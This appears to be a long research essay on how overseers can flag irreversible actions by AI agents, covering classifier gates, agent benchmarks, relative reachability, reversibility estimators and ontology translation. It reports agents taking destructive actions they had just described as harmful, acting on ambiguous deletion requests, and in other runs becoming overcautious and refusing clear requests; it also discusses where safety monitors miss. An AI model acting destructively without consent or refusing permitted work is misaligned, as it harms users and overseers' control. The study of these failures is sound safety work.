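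These additions address the problem that made fixed labels fail, which is that the same call can have different outcomes. But someone at Anthropic had to realise that unsaved changes matter to `git reset --hard` and arrange for the classifier to receive information about them. A language model can judge commands that nobody listed, but people still have to anticipate which facts about the world it will need.

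### Marks from developers and a model for the middle group

Microsoft's *Magentic-UI* (July 2025) combines fixed labels with a model's judgment more explicitly. Developers mark each type of action as "always", "maybe" or "never" irreversible. The system asks the user before any action marked "always", such as uploading a file, and goes ahead with any marked "never", such as scrolling down a page. A language model decides whether to ask only for actions marked "maybe", such as clicking a button, which could close a menu or buy a plane ticket.

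The model's instructions cover more than irreversibility. The model should require approval if the action could affect anyone's safety, privacy or data, or if undoing it would take complex steps, and it should ask when in doubt. It also receives the history of the task. Unlike auto mode's, the instructions have no general exception for things the user has asked for, so a user who asks for a pizza can still expect to confirm the payment. This makes errors about consent less likely but causes more interruptions.

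In a study where 12 participants ordered a pizza, some of the guard's approval requests seemed unnecessary. Six participants saw no need to approve adding an item to the shopping cart, which they considered low-risk. Four wanted approval for payments, and two preferred extra requests to missing an important decision. Anyone can remove an item from a cart, so the guard was stricter here than the word "irreversible" requires. The participants were judging which requests felt worthwhile, so their answers do not show how many irreversible actions the guard let through.

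### Knowing a fact and acting on it

Auto mode and Magentic-UI both use a separate model to apply the criterion. An overseer could instead write the criterion into the agent's own instructions and trust the agent to stop. The agent would then need to have the relevant concept and use it at the right moment. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested these two abilities separately in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*.

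In a typical task, a user asks the agent to "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva". The agent can search for reservations, open one to read it, and cancel one with a tool whose description warns that the action is permanent. Its general instructions state only its role, such as travel assistant. The researchers wrote 16 such tasks and varied whether one or two records matched the user's description and, if two did, how much the search results showed about the second. They ran 36 agents, 80 times each in almost every condition, and tested three of the newest models separately.

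| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents: runs in which they acted | Three newest models: runs in which they acted |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two matches, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two matches, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

A count of two is enough to show that the request is ambiguous, but the earlier agents acted in more than half of the runs in which they received that count. To test whether they had understood it, the researchers ran a probe without the cancellation tool, in which the user only asked how many reservations fitted the description. Of the 35 agents that took the probe, 26 answered "two" at least 90% of the time, but 15 of those 26 acted in more than half of their runs when they had the tool. Qwen3 Coder Next, an open model from Alibaba, reported two matches in 99%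 of its probes and acted in 95% of its runs with the tool.

Some agents mentioned the count in their written reasoning just before they acted. MiniMax M2 and several others did so in at least 85% of the runs in which they went ahead.

The probe shows that an agent can report the number, but not that it understands that "the reservation" no longer picks out a single booking. An agent might have both facts and never connect them. The phrasing of the request also matters. In a second set of tasks, the user asked the agent to delete a folder or remove a similar record that, according to the data, still had one item attached. Agents that acted reliably on valid requests went ahead in 67% of these runs. When the user added that the folder was empty, which the count contradicted, they went ahead in 28%. They seem to have checked an explicit statement against the data more readily than an unstated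 assumption.

None of these agents had a criterion telling them when to ask. When Zhao and colleagues instructed agents to ask if a description fitted more than one record, the share of runs in which agents acted when the count of matching records was two fell from 54% to 9%. But many agents applied the instruction indiscriminately, and 16 of the 36 now acted in at most a quarter of runs even when only one record matched and the request was clear. Only seven reliably acted when one record matched and mostly held back when two did. If an overseer writes a criterion into an agent's prompt and dangerous actions fall, the agent may therefore only have become reluctant to act at all.

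When the search gave a count, the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6, always opened the second record and never acted, so on this task, at least, they used what they knew. But when the search hid the second record completely, they acted almost every time.

No agent could have done better in that situation without also asking more often when there was only one record. The researchers proved that if nothing the agent can look up differs between the one-record and two-record cases, the agent is equally likely to act before asking in both. They also proved that any extra check that relies on the same information, such as a new instruction or a gate in front of the tool, reduces both probabilities by the same amount. The same reasoning applies to auto mode. Where the messages and commands were identical, the classifier could not distinguish a harmless `git reset --hard` from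 a destructive one until Anthropic gave it the repository's status.

In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between noticing a problem and stopping. They gave 17 models 263 pairs of tasks, with each pair differing in a single detail that made it wrong to proceed with one of the tasks. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. On the tasks where agents should have held back, they did so about as often when the task would change something (58.5%) as when it only asked for information (61.8%). When the reason to stop emerged during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had received it in a tool's output.

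An agent can also describe the damage accurately and then cause it. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested agents that had done their work correctly but were wrongly told, by a user or in a project file, that it had caused a problem. In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol acknowledged that there was no replacement and that removing the certificate would disable secure connections, but removed it anyway. Better translation between the agent's concepts and the overseer's would not have helped, because the agent had already stated the consequence in terms any overseer would understand.

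A gate in front of the tools prevented most of this damage. It held back deletions and reversals until the agent cited new, checkable evidence or the user confirmed a second time. Across two models, the share of runs that damaged correct work fell from 41.9% to 11.9%. Putting the same demand for evidence in the agent's instructions lowered the share almost as much, to 13.2%. Every accusation in the benchmark was false, so Mao and colleagues could not measure how often the gate would delay a necessary correction.

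### Commands, plans and concepts

On familiar software tasks, the classifier seems to apply the word "destructive" in a written rule to commands much as the overseer means it. In the August study, it blocked 89% of the clearly dangerous commands, and when it missed real ones, it had usually made a mistake about consent. This is not very surprising, because programmers have written a great deal about force-pushes and deleted databases, and language models have learned from that writing. The classifier and the overseer therefore learned the concept from much the same source.

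The evidence does not extend to the agent's own concepts, because the classifier never receives them. In place of the agent's internal state z, it works from the user's messages u and the agent's tool calls c. In effect, auto mode computes

F(φ′(u, c)),

where φ′ translates messages and commands, both of which are in languages that people designed, into the overseer's terms. Auto mode thus avoids the mismatch between the agent's ontology and the overseer's without resolving it.

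Like a fixed label, the classifier can't take on an agent's mistaken belief, such as the one the PocketOS agent held. It also receives earlier tool calls, so if an agent deletes a backup and later tries to delete the original, the classifier has the information to connect the two actions.

Under the same design, the classifier receives nothing about what the agent intends but has not yet put into a command. If the agent plans to delete both copies and starts with the backup, the classifier has to judge that first deletion without knowing the plan. Finding out what the agent expects to happen would require some access to its world model, for instance by reading its internal activations. The classifier also never runs when an agent causes a loss by doing nothing, such as by letting an option expire.

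## Relative reachability: irreversibility measured in the agent's own states

An overseer could try to define irreversibility without mentioning files, money or any other human concept. An agent's world model predicts which states lead to which, so the agent can calculate which states an action would put out of reach. An action that puts many states out of reach counts as highly irreversible, whatever those states contain. The overseer then tests z directly instead of computing F(φ(z)), and seems to need no translation map.

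Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at DeepMind developed this idea in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). They worked on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a reward, and wanted agents to avoid needless damage that nobody had thought to list. For example, a robot carrying a box across a room should go round a vase even if its reward includes no penalty for breaking it.

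### The penalty and its baseline

The reachability of a state y from a state x is

R(x; y) = max E[γ^N],

where N is the number of steps from x to y, E is the average over chance events, and the maximum is over all the ways in which the agent could act. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ = 1 and the world is predictable, R is 1 when the agent can reach y at all and 0 when it can't. A smaller γ lowers R for distant states, so a slow recovery counts as a partial loss.

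To judge an action, the method compares the resulting state s with a baseline state s′. Relative reachability is the average loss over the set S of all states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0), summed over every x in S.

During training, the agent's reward at each step falls by β × d, where β sets the strength of the penalty. A large task reward can outweigh this penalty, so an agent whose task is to make an omelette can still break eggs. An overseer could also use d as a flagging criterion by setting a threshold and making the agent ask whenever d exceeds it, but Krakovna and colleagues tested only the penalty.

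Earlier methods checked only whether the agent could return to the baseline. Any irreversible action then incurs the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking ninety-nine more. Relative reachability averages the loss of reachability over all states, so the penalty grows with the damage.

The obvious baseline, the agent's starting state, can penalize the agent for changes it did not cause. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer, who eats it. Every state with uneaten sushi is then unreachable, and the agent can avoid the resulting penalty by taking the dish off the belt.

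Using a baseline in which the agent has done nothing since the start removes that incentive but creates another. Suppose the agent is rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt that would otherwise carry it to destruction. The vase is broken in the baseline, so the agent can collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to end the penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues therefore favoured a stepwise baseline, the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. To catch delayed effects, the method also simulates doing nothing from both states and compares the futures. This would help with the soft-deleted file from Google Cloud, because doing nothing after the delete command leads to a permanent loss a week later. It would not help with the expiring option, because an agent that lets the option lapse has done exactly what the baseline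 does, so d is zero. Doing nothing can also be an unsafe baseline. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a driver who does nothing on a winding road will crash, so an agent driving the car would not be penalised for spilling coffee in it.

Their 2018 experiments used small grids of squares. With γ = 0.99, relative reachability gave these results:

| Test | Start as baseline | Never having acted | Stepwise |
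|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi: leaves the customer's dish alone | No | Yes | Yes |
| Vase: doesn't put the rescued vase back | Yes | No | Yes |
| Box: avoids jamming a box in a corner | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the box test, the agent had to push a box aside to reach its goal. The quickest route jammed the box permanently in a corner, while a slower route left it movable. Neither route allowed a return to the exact starting state, so the older check, which measured whether the agent could return to the baseline, didn't distinguish between them and failed with every baseline.

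These results showed that the formula could produce the intended behaviour, but the conditions were very favourable. The researchers computed reachability between all pairs of states and used a perfect simulator to determine what would happen if the agent did nothing. For each penalty, they also chose the value of β that scored best on a measure of what the designer really wanted. The agent never received this measure, but the designer's preferences still influenced the results through the choice of β.

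### Learning whether there is a way back

Nobody can compute reachability between all the states of a real robot or computer, so other researchers have trained networks to estimate whether an agent could recover.

In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies, or rules for choosing actions, together. One attempts the task, and the other, the reset policy, tries to return the agent to a starting state. The reset policy is rewarded for reaching states that resemble the start, such as standing upright for a walking robot, and from this reward it learns to estimate how well a reset would go after each possible action. The agent takes an action only if the estimate is above a threshold. Otherwise, the reset policy takes over. In a small gridworld, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 led to 78% fewer cases where the agent got stuck and needed an outside reset, without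 increasing the number of steps it took to solve the task.

In *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), Grinsztajn and colleagues trained a network to judge which of two observations from the same run came first. If one state nearly always follows another, the agent probably can't return from the second to the first. If each comes first about half the time, this suggests that the agent moves freely between them. In simple test environments, agents that used this precedence estimator to rule out actions learned to cause no side effects, even without access to the task's reward.

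The order of events also reflects the agent's habits. If an office agent always opened the accounts before the calendar, that harmless step would look irreversible. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) raised this problem in *Learning to Undo*, and also criticised the estimator's short time window, its single threshold for every situation and its inability to undo a mistake. Their replacement records how often the agent returns to a state within K steps of leaving it. They combined this with a rollback that puts the agent back where it was after a bad step, and reduced falls in a cliff-walking game by more than 99.8%. Most of the benefit came from the rollback. But a step that can be rolled back is reversible, so the result is only weak evidence that the method can recognise irreversible steps.

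*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) identified another weakness. An object that has fallen out of a robot's reach and one resting safely on a table both produce a run of identical observations, so the network has no order to learn. Shaik and Venkataraman built simulated tasks with traps of adjustable size. To check whether a state was recoverable, they saved it in the simulator and searched for a way back. Agents using *Leave no Trace* got stuck in nearly every run with the largest traps, but never in matching tasks where the trap was escapable.

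Shaik and Venkataraman then trained their own estimator of whether an agent could return and used it to override dangerous actions. This reduced the share of stuck runs from 63% to zero with small traps, but only from 93% to 91% with the largest. A version that got its answers directly from the simulator never got stuck, so the failures came from the learned components. Even rare errors add up over a long run. If each step carries a 0.1% chance of an irreversible mistake, an agent has only about a 0.7% chance (0.999^5000) of avoiding one for 5,000 steps.

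An agent can also use such an estimate to decide when to ask a person for help. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses a classifier to check whether the agent's current state looks irreversible. This can get help for an agent that is already stuck, but a flagging criterion has to identify an irreversible step before the agent takes it.

All of these learned methods test whether the agent can return to a set of states that a person chose. Relative reachability averages over every state, so it might seem to avoid that choice.

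### A document and its version history

The following hypothetical example does not come from any of these papers. A document contains either its old text or its current text, and its version history is either kept or erased, which makes four states. The agent can switch freely between the two texts, but erasing the history is permanent. The example uses γ = 1 and the stepwise baseline.

While the history exists, the agent can reach all four states. After erasing it, the agent can reach only the two without a history. The penalty is therefore 2/4 = 0.5 for erasing the history and 0 for rewriting the text. If the threshold is 0.4, the agent must ask before erasing the history but not before editing the text, which is probably what the overseer wants.

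Suppose the agent's world model records only the text. It has two states, and erasing the history changes neither, so the penalty for erasure is 0. Even if the model predicts the text perfectly, no calculation inside it can reveal the loss.

A more detailed model brings different problems. Suppose the model also counts entries in a log that starts empty and holds up to nine. Every save or erasure adds an entry, and nobody can remove one. This gives 4 × 10 = 40 states. From the starting state the agent can reach 36 of them, but after an ordinary edit it can reach only 32, because it can't return to an empty log. The penalty for the edit is 4/40 = 0.1. After erasing the history, the agent can reach only 17 states, so the penalty is 19/40 = 0.475. That is still more than the penalty for one edit, but less than the total of 0.5 for five edits.

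Details that the agent can change freely also affect the measure. In one variant of the example, the program can display any of eight earlier versions beside the text as long as the history exists, which splits each of the two states with a history into eight. In another, erasing the history frees space that can hold any of eight other files, which splits each state without a history into eight.

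| What the model records | States | Cost of an edit | Cost of erasing the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and history | 4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Text only | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Text, history and log | 40 | 0.10 | 0.475 |
| Text, history and displayed version | 18 | 0 | 16/18 = 0.89 |
| Text, history and use of the freed space | 18 | 0 | 2/18 = 0.11 |

The agent takes the same action on the same document in every row, yet a threshold of 0.4 would flag the erasure in three models and miss it in two. The verdict depends on how finely the model divides its states and on how much each state counts. An overseer who cares about the version history has to ensure that the model records it and that other details don't outweigh it. The criterion therefore still includes "version history", through the choice of which states matter.

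### Models that leave something out

Like the text-only model, learned world models drop facts that matter. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) applies reachability inside such a model for robots. Its filter uses the model's internal states to compute whether the robot can still avoid failure, and overrides actions that would make failure unavoidable.

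Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, proved that if two situations produce the same internal state, any filter that relies on that state must treat the same action identically in both. They tested a model that steers a simulated ball through a maze containing one movable block, using 600 pairs of scenes. The scenes in each pair differed only in where the block was, so that the same push was dangerous in one and safe in the other. The block was visible in the camera images, but the filter based on the planner's world model could not distinguish the two scenes in any pair. It rejected both pushes in 484 pairs and allowed both in 116.

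Mootz and colleagues had set the filter to miss about 2% of dangerous pushes, and it missed 1.8%. But it missed 15.3% of the pushes that were dangerous only because of the block. An overseer who measured only the overall false negative rate would have had no reason to suspect that the model ignored blocks.

Adding safety labels to the world model's training helped little, and its filter separated only 10% of the pairs. A separate network trained only on the labels separated 86%, and its filter refused about half as many safe actions. The experiment covers one maze and one world model, but it suggests that a model trained to predict may need a second representation built around what the overseer cares about. Whoever labels the data for that network must first decide what counts as dangerous.

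Sometimes the model's sensors don't capture the missing fact. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax overheated. The filter failed to lift the pan in time in 85% of trials with only an ordinary camera, but succeeded in all 20 when an infrared camera was added. The researchers added that camera because they knew temperature mattered.

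### Weights, goals and tasks

Krakovna and colleagues recognised that people value some states far more than others and proposed giving each state a weight, perhaps learned from human feedback. In the document example, such weights correct the two 18-state models. If the states with a history share half the total weight and those without one share the rest, the penalty for erasure is 0.5 in both. The log is harder to handle, because only someone who understood it would think to put all the weight on the four states with a full log, which would remove the penalty for early edits and set the penalty for erasure at 0.5. In the text-only model no weights help, because no state records the history. Before overseers can assign any weight to "history kept", they also have to find the states in the agent's model that fit the description.

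Overseers could point to an example instead of describing the states. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a robot's safety constraint change while the robot is running, by treating states as failures if they are similar enough to a given one in the model's internal representation. This method can't separate states that the model represents identically. A text-only model would represent a document the same way with or without its history, so an example of a document that has lost its history would also match one that still has it.

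A more radical reply is that states are the wrong thing to measure. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019), TurnTrout argues that an event matters to people because it changes their ability to get what they want. A $20,000 bonus would feel just as significant to someone who didn't know what anything is made of. Attainable utility, a measure based on this view, replaces the list of states with a list of goals and records how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve each one. The goals might even be random, since losing power or resources would make most of them harder to achieve.

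In the document example, the result still depends on the model's detail when the goals are random. Suppose each goal assigns every state an independent random value between 0 and 1, and the agent can settle in the best state it can reach. The expected best of n such values is n/(n + 1). In the four-state model, erasure lowers this from 4/5 to 2/3, a loss of 0.13. The loss is 0.28 or 0.006 in the two 18-state models, and again zero in the text-only model. TurnTrout's version applies to the agent's observations instead of states of the world, so the detail of the observations determines the result. Overseers can instead choose goals that people care about. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) generalises the method to accept any scoring functions and adjusts the penalty's strength as the agent runs, which yields guarantees on how often violations occur, but somebody still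 has to supply functions that score the right things.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, replaced states with tasks that someone might want done later. Under this approach, breaking a vase is bad because nobody can then put flowers in it. They tested the idea in puzzles where the agent collected coins and could jam boxes against walls to reach them faster. Collecting a coin is irreversible, so an agent rewarded for being able to return to the start lost that reward whether or not it jammed boxes. It jammed two in the smaller puzzle and three in the larger. An agent with the future-task reward jammed none in the smaller puzzle. The exact method ran out of memory on the larger one, where a neural network approximation averaged about one jammed box per run.

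In these tests, however, each task was to reach one particular state, and every state was equally likely to be the goal. Krakovna and colleagues showed that in a predictable world this setup creates the same incentives as relative reachability, so the same problem with the document would arise.

Broader tasks work better. Suppose there are two, "show the current text" and "show who changed what in March", with equal weight. Erasing the history makes the second impossible and incurs a penalty of 0.5, whatever else the model records about displays, disk space or a log with room to spare. Only the text-only model still fails, because it cannot represent the second task. Such tasks would also let an overseer list outcomes to protect instead of actions to stop. If one task is "the user can read last month's report", an accurate model would assign a penalty to deleting the report, overwriting it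 or destroying its encryption key, even if the overseer had never heard of encryption keys. But to score the task, the method needs a test for which of the agent's states are ones in which the user can read the report, and that test has to serve as φ for this one concept.

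## The corridor example: translating a criterion between two known models

A translation map is easiest to construct when both models are written out in full. De Blanc (2011) worked through a small case like this, using the term "ontological crisis" for when an agent's new model leaves its old goal without a clear meaning. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *ontological crisis* also applies the term to people, such as a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild the goals that rested on it. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, credits de Blanc with introducing the ontology identification problem.

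One of the examples is an agent that uses classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not refer to them at all. The agent may then predict events better but have no way to calculate how well those events meet its goal.

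Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, which stay the same whatever model it adopts. De Blanc rejects this because programmers care about the world, and an input signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate. A flagging criterion based on a folder listing would likewise miss the destroyed encryption key. De Blanc instead proposes that a programmer write the goal for one simple model. Before anybody turns the agent on, a fixed procedure then translates that goal to every other model the agent might adopt.

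### Two models written as matrices

The method works on finite state models. Such a model has a fixed list of states, which the agent doesn't observe directly. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. It then produces an observation with probabilities that depend on the new state.

For each action x, a transition matrix Tˣ has one column per current state, listing the probability of each next state. A single output matrix A also has one column per state, listing the probability of each observation. A model with n states therefore has one n × n transition matrix for each action, plus the output matrix.

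Call the old model O₀ and the new one O₁. The translation map φ runs from O₁ to O₀, because the agent now plans in O₁ but the goal applies only to states of O₀. The map is stochastic, which means that it gives each new state a probability distribution over old states instead of a single counterpart. If U is a utility function on the old states, the translated goal is the composition U∘φ. A flagging criterion F carries over in the same way, with F(φ(z)) now a weighted average over the old states:

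(F∘φ)(z) = Σ F(h) × φ(h | z), summed over every old state h.

The result can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the overseer also needs a threshold.

### Choosing the map by how well it predicts

The map φ should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models are identical apart from those names, φ should match each state to its counterpart, and if they are nearly identical, φ should come close to doing so. De Blanc reasons that two models of the same reality should resemble each other.

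To measure the resemblance, the method adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, which need not be an exact inverse of φ. The two maps let each model simulate the other, which computer scientists call bisimulation. Translating a new state into the old model with φ, applying an action there, and translating the result back with φ⁻¹ should give a result close to the new model's prediction for that action. The old model's predictions should likewise be recoverable from the new model. Observations need only one translation. A new state's observations should match those of the old state that φ maps it to, and an old state's observations should match those of the new state that φ⁻¹ maps it to.

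Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the error. For a true distribution P and an approximation Q,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) × ln(P(i)/Q(i)), summed over every outcome i.

It is zero when the two agree and infinite when Q rules out something that P allows. If P makes one outcome certain, D is simply −ln of the probability that Q gives to that outcome. For matrices, D is the sum over columns, and the method looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise

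Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ‖φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ‖φT₁ˣφ⁻¹)] + D(A₁‖A₀φ) + D(A₀‖A₁φ⁻¹).

The last two terms follow the paper's prose description. Its printed formula multiplies each output matrix by both maps, which is impossible because the matrices' shapes don't match.

### A corridor with one more cell

In the worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it moves into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

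De Blanc searched for the maps by hill-climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small changes that reduce the error. The search reached several local optima, maps that no small change improves although a better one may exist elsewhere. The best of ten runs gave this φ:

| New cell | Counterpart in the old corridor |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | Cell 1 |
| 2 | Cell 2 |
| 3 (middle) | Cell 2 with probability 0.503, cell 3 with probability 0.496 |
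| 4 | Cell 3 |
| 5 (right end) | Cell 4 |

The goal assigns 1 to old cell 4 and 0 to every other cell, so the translated goal assigns 1 to new cell 5 and 0 to every other cell. The agent should still go to the right end, and a criterion that flagged the right-hand cell would translate just as exactly.

The goal could also be read another way. In the old corridor, "the right end" and "three steps from the left end" described the same cell, and the goal specified that cell but not the reason for choosing it. De Blanc concedes that one could, with a stretch, send the agent to the cell next to the right end, since the corridor is longer than expected. The method maps the old right end to the new one because the agent can see when it is there, so a map that put the right end elsewhere would predict the wrong observations.

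The translation is less accurate for the middle cell. Suppose the agent starts there and moves right. φ maps the middle cell to old cells 2 and 3 with about equal probability, so the move leads to old cell 3 or 4. Translating back with the published φ⁻¹ gives a probability of only 0.360 to new cell 4, the correct answer, and 0.496 to new cell 5. De Blanc observes that a state translated to the other model and back nearly returns to itself, but the middle cell does so with a probability of 0.276, and each of its neighbours is a more likely result.

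### A flag near the middle

The following calculation is not in de Blanc's paper. Suppose somebody has laid out papers on the floor of one cell, and the agent would ruin them by rolling over them. Neither model records the papers. The overseer, who also thinks of the corridor as four cells, requires the agent to ask before it enters the cell where they lie. Applying the published φ to this criterion gives the following values:

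| Cell flagged in the old corridor | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the agent must ask before entering the middle cell if the overseer flagged old cell 2, but not if the overseer flagged old cell 3. Nothing about the papers explains the difference. If the overseer flagged old cell 3 and the papers are in the middle cell, the agent destroys them without asking.

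The difference doesn't come from the corridor either. Both corridors are symmetric, so reversing the published map left to right gives another that fits equally well, with 0.503 and 0.496 swapped. If the search had ended at that map, the two verdicts would have been swapped too. A more even map fits slightly better than both. It splits the middle cell exactly in half, and its φ⁻¹ sends each of the old inner cells to its nearer counterpart with probability 0.71 and to the middle with probability 0.29. Its total error is about 6.79, compared with 6.88 for the published maps. The middle cell then scores exactly 0.5 under either criterion, so the verdict depends on whether the overseer wrote "at least 0.5" or "more than 0.5".

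The value 0.503 comes from the fit between two models that both leave out the papers, so it is not the probability that the papers are in the middle cell. The agent may be certain of its position and of the corridor's five cells, and nothing it learns by travelling the corridor would change the number. Somebody has to look at the floor to find out whether the papers are in the middle cell.

With a lower threshold of 0.1, the agent would ask before entering the middle cell under either criterion, though it would also ask some unnecessary questions. Because the map is a readable table, the overseer could also notice the split in advance and decide what to do about that cell. Without such a check, the fault would be easy to miss, since four of the five cells behave as expected. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* reproduces a typology in which Stuart Armstrong similarly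 rates a crisis that adds a lot of noise to the agent's goal as more dangerous than one that scrambles the goal, because people are more likely to detect the scrambling.

### Predictive fit and what the criterion protects

The quantity that the method minimises does not include F, so the search would return the same φ whether the papers were worthless or irreplaceable. A concept translates well if it affects what the agent will observe or where its actions will lead, and otherwise its translation can be arbitrary.

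Some kinds of irreversibility do make such a difference. If one cell were a pit that the agent could never leave, its column in each transition matrix would differ from every other column, and a map that matched it to an ordinary cell would predict badly. The method should therefore do fairly well with a criterion about traps for the agent itself. Ruining the papers is different because the loss falls on somebody else, and the agent can move and see exactly as before.

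The choice of error measure also affects the flags. In the forum thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader asked why the paper used Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is asymmetric. This choice helps explain why the middle cell splits. Suppose φ sent that cell entirely to old cell 2 and everything else stayed as published. A move left would then lead to old cell 1 and back to new cell 1, so the true result, new cell 2, would have a probability of zero and the error would be infinite. Under a measure that penalized such misses less, the middle cell might map entirely to one side. The agent would then ask in some cases and not in others, and the overseer would have no intermediate value as a warning.

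Other research on comparing models does take account of what matters. *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) treats two states as equivalent only if every action brings the same immediate reward in both, as well as the same chances of moving to equivalent states. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, extend this approach to states in two different models. Their distance is

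d(s, s′) = max over actions a of { |R₁(s, a) − R₂(s′, a)| + γ × W },

where R₁ and R₂ are the two models' reward functions, γ is a discount as in relative reachability, and W is the least cost of turning one state's distribution of next states into the other's, with d itself as the cost. They proved that the best achievable long-run rewards from the two states never differ by more than d. With a flag in place of the reward, this measure would keep a protected cell apart from an unprotected one even if the agent's movements and observations were the same in both.

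But the formula requires both reward functions, and in an ontological crisis the new one is missing. An overseer who could supply flags for the states of the new model would not need to translate the old criterion. A partial version may be of some use, where the overseer judges a few of the new states and the distance is used to extend those judgments to similar ones, but the overseer would have to pick states like the middle cell to judge.

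Equally good maps can also arise in models larger than a small corridor. D'Acunto, Zennaro and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle*, learn a map from a detailed causal model to a coarser one, for instance from small regions of the brain to its lobes. They require that translating from the coarse model to the detailed one and back recovers the original, and in their main application they also minimise Kullback-Leibler divergence. In that setting, a map and its negative, which reverses every sign, fit the data equally well. An overseer who wanted to flag unusually high activity in a lobe could therefore get a rule that flags unusually low activity. The method uses advance knowledge of which regions belong to which lobe, but that doesn't settle the sign. D'Acunto and colleagues state that a map can satisfy all their conditions without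 being the true one.

### Models that somebody has to write out

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and offers it as a starting point. It applies only to finite state models that share actions and observations, and doesn't cover cases where the agent gets new sensors, the two models divide time differently, or their states vary continuously. The search always returns some map, even if no good one exists, and a low error doesn't guarantee a faithful translation. Another reader in the forum thread thought it was premature to look for specific algorithms while so many philosophical questions about the choice of ontology remained open.

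The method is also intractable for large models. A computer system described by 30 yes-or-no facts has 2³⁰ states, about a billion, so the transition matrix for a single action would have about 10¹⁸ entries. Programmers could reduce that number by describing the system by its parts and relations, but de Blanc leaves finding maps between such structured models to others.

Better algorithms might handle larger models, but a more basic requirement is that both models exist as explicit lists of states with known probabilities. The overseer of an office agent has never written down a transition matrix for "deleting files", and a neural network's world model, if it has one, is spread across billions of numbers that nobody has labeled as states. The corridor's middle cell was easy to find because all of φ fits in a five-row table.

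## The diamond maximiser: finding a concept in an unknown representation

De Blanc's method needs two models written out as tables of probabilities. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a reference site about mathematics and AI alignment, asks what programmers can do when they know exactly what they want but not how the agent will represent it. It uses the example of an imaginary diamond-making agent and asks what program, given unlimited computing power, would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond.

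Diamond is a useful example because it can be defined exactly. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) defines a carbon atom as any nucleus with six protons, and the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. The agent's score is the total time that all carbon atoms spend bonded in this way. Because the goal is so simple, any remaining difficulty can't come from the complexity of human values.

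Yudkowsky also describes an easier version, in which the agent runs on a computer outside the world it acts on and meets no agents like itself. Ontology identification is probably the main difficulty left in that version. In a comment on the page, Christiano doubted that making diamond was much easier than the problem people really care about.

### What an exact definition leaves open

Arbital separates two gaps in the programmers' knowledge. The first is an unknown substrate, where the programmers may not know what diamond is ultimately made of. Protons consist of quarks, and quarks might consist of something nobody has discovered. The second is an unknown representation, where even programmers who know the physics perfectly may be unable to find the diamonds in the agent's model.

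The criterion "do not destroy records without asking" applies to records held on disks and in databases. Engineers built these systems, so we understand them much better than fundamental physics, although destroying an encryption key can still have effects an overseer doesn't expect. Most of the difficulty is in finding the concept of a record in the agent's representation. If the agent is a neural network, someone can know how disks work without knowing which of the network's internal numbers stand for a record.

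The criterion also requires less than the diamond goal, because it needs only a yes-or-no answer about the next action, while a maximiser has to rank all possible futures by how much diamond they contain.

### AIXI: predictions without marked contents

AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every computer program that might turn its actions into the observations and rewards it receives, and gives more weight to shorter ones. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward according to the programs that fit its experience so far.

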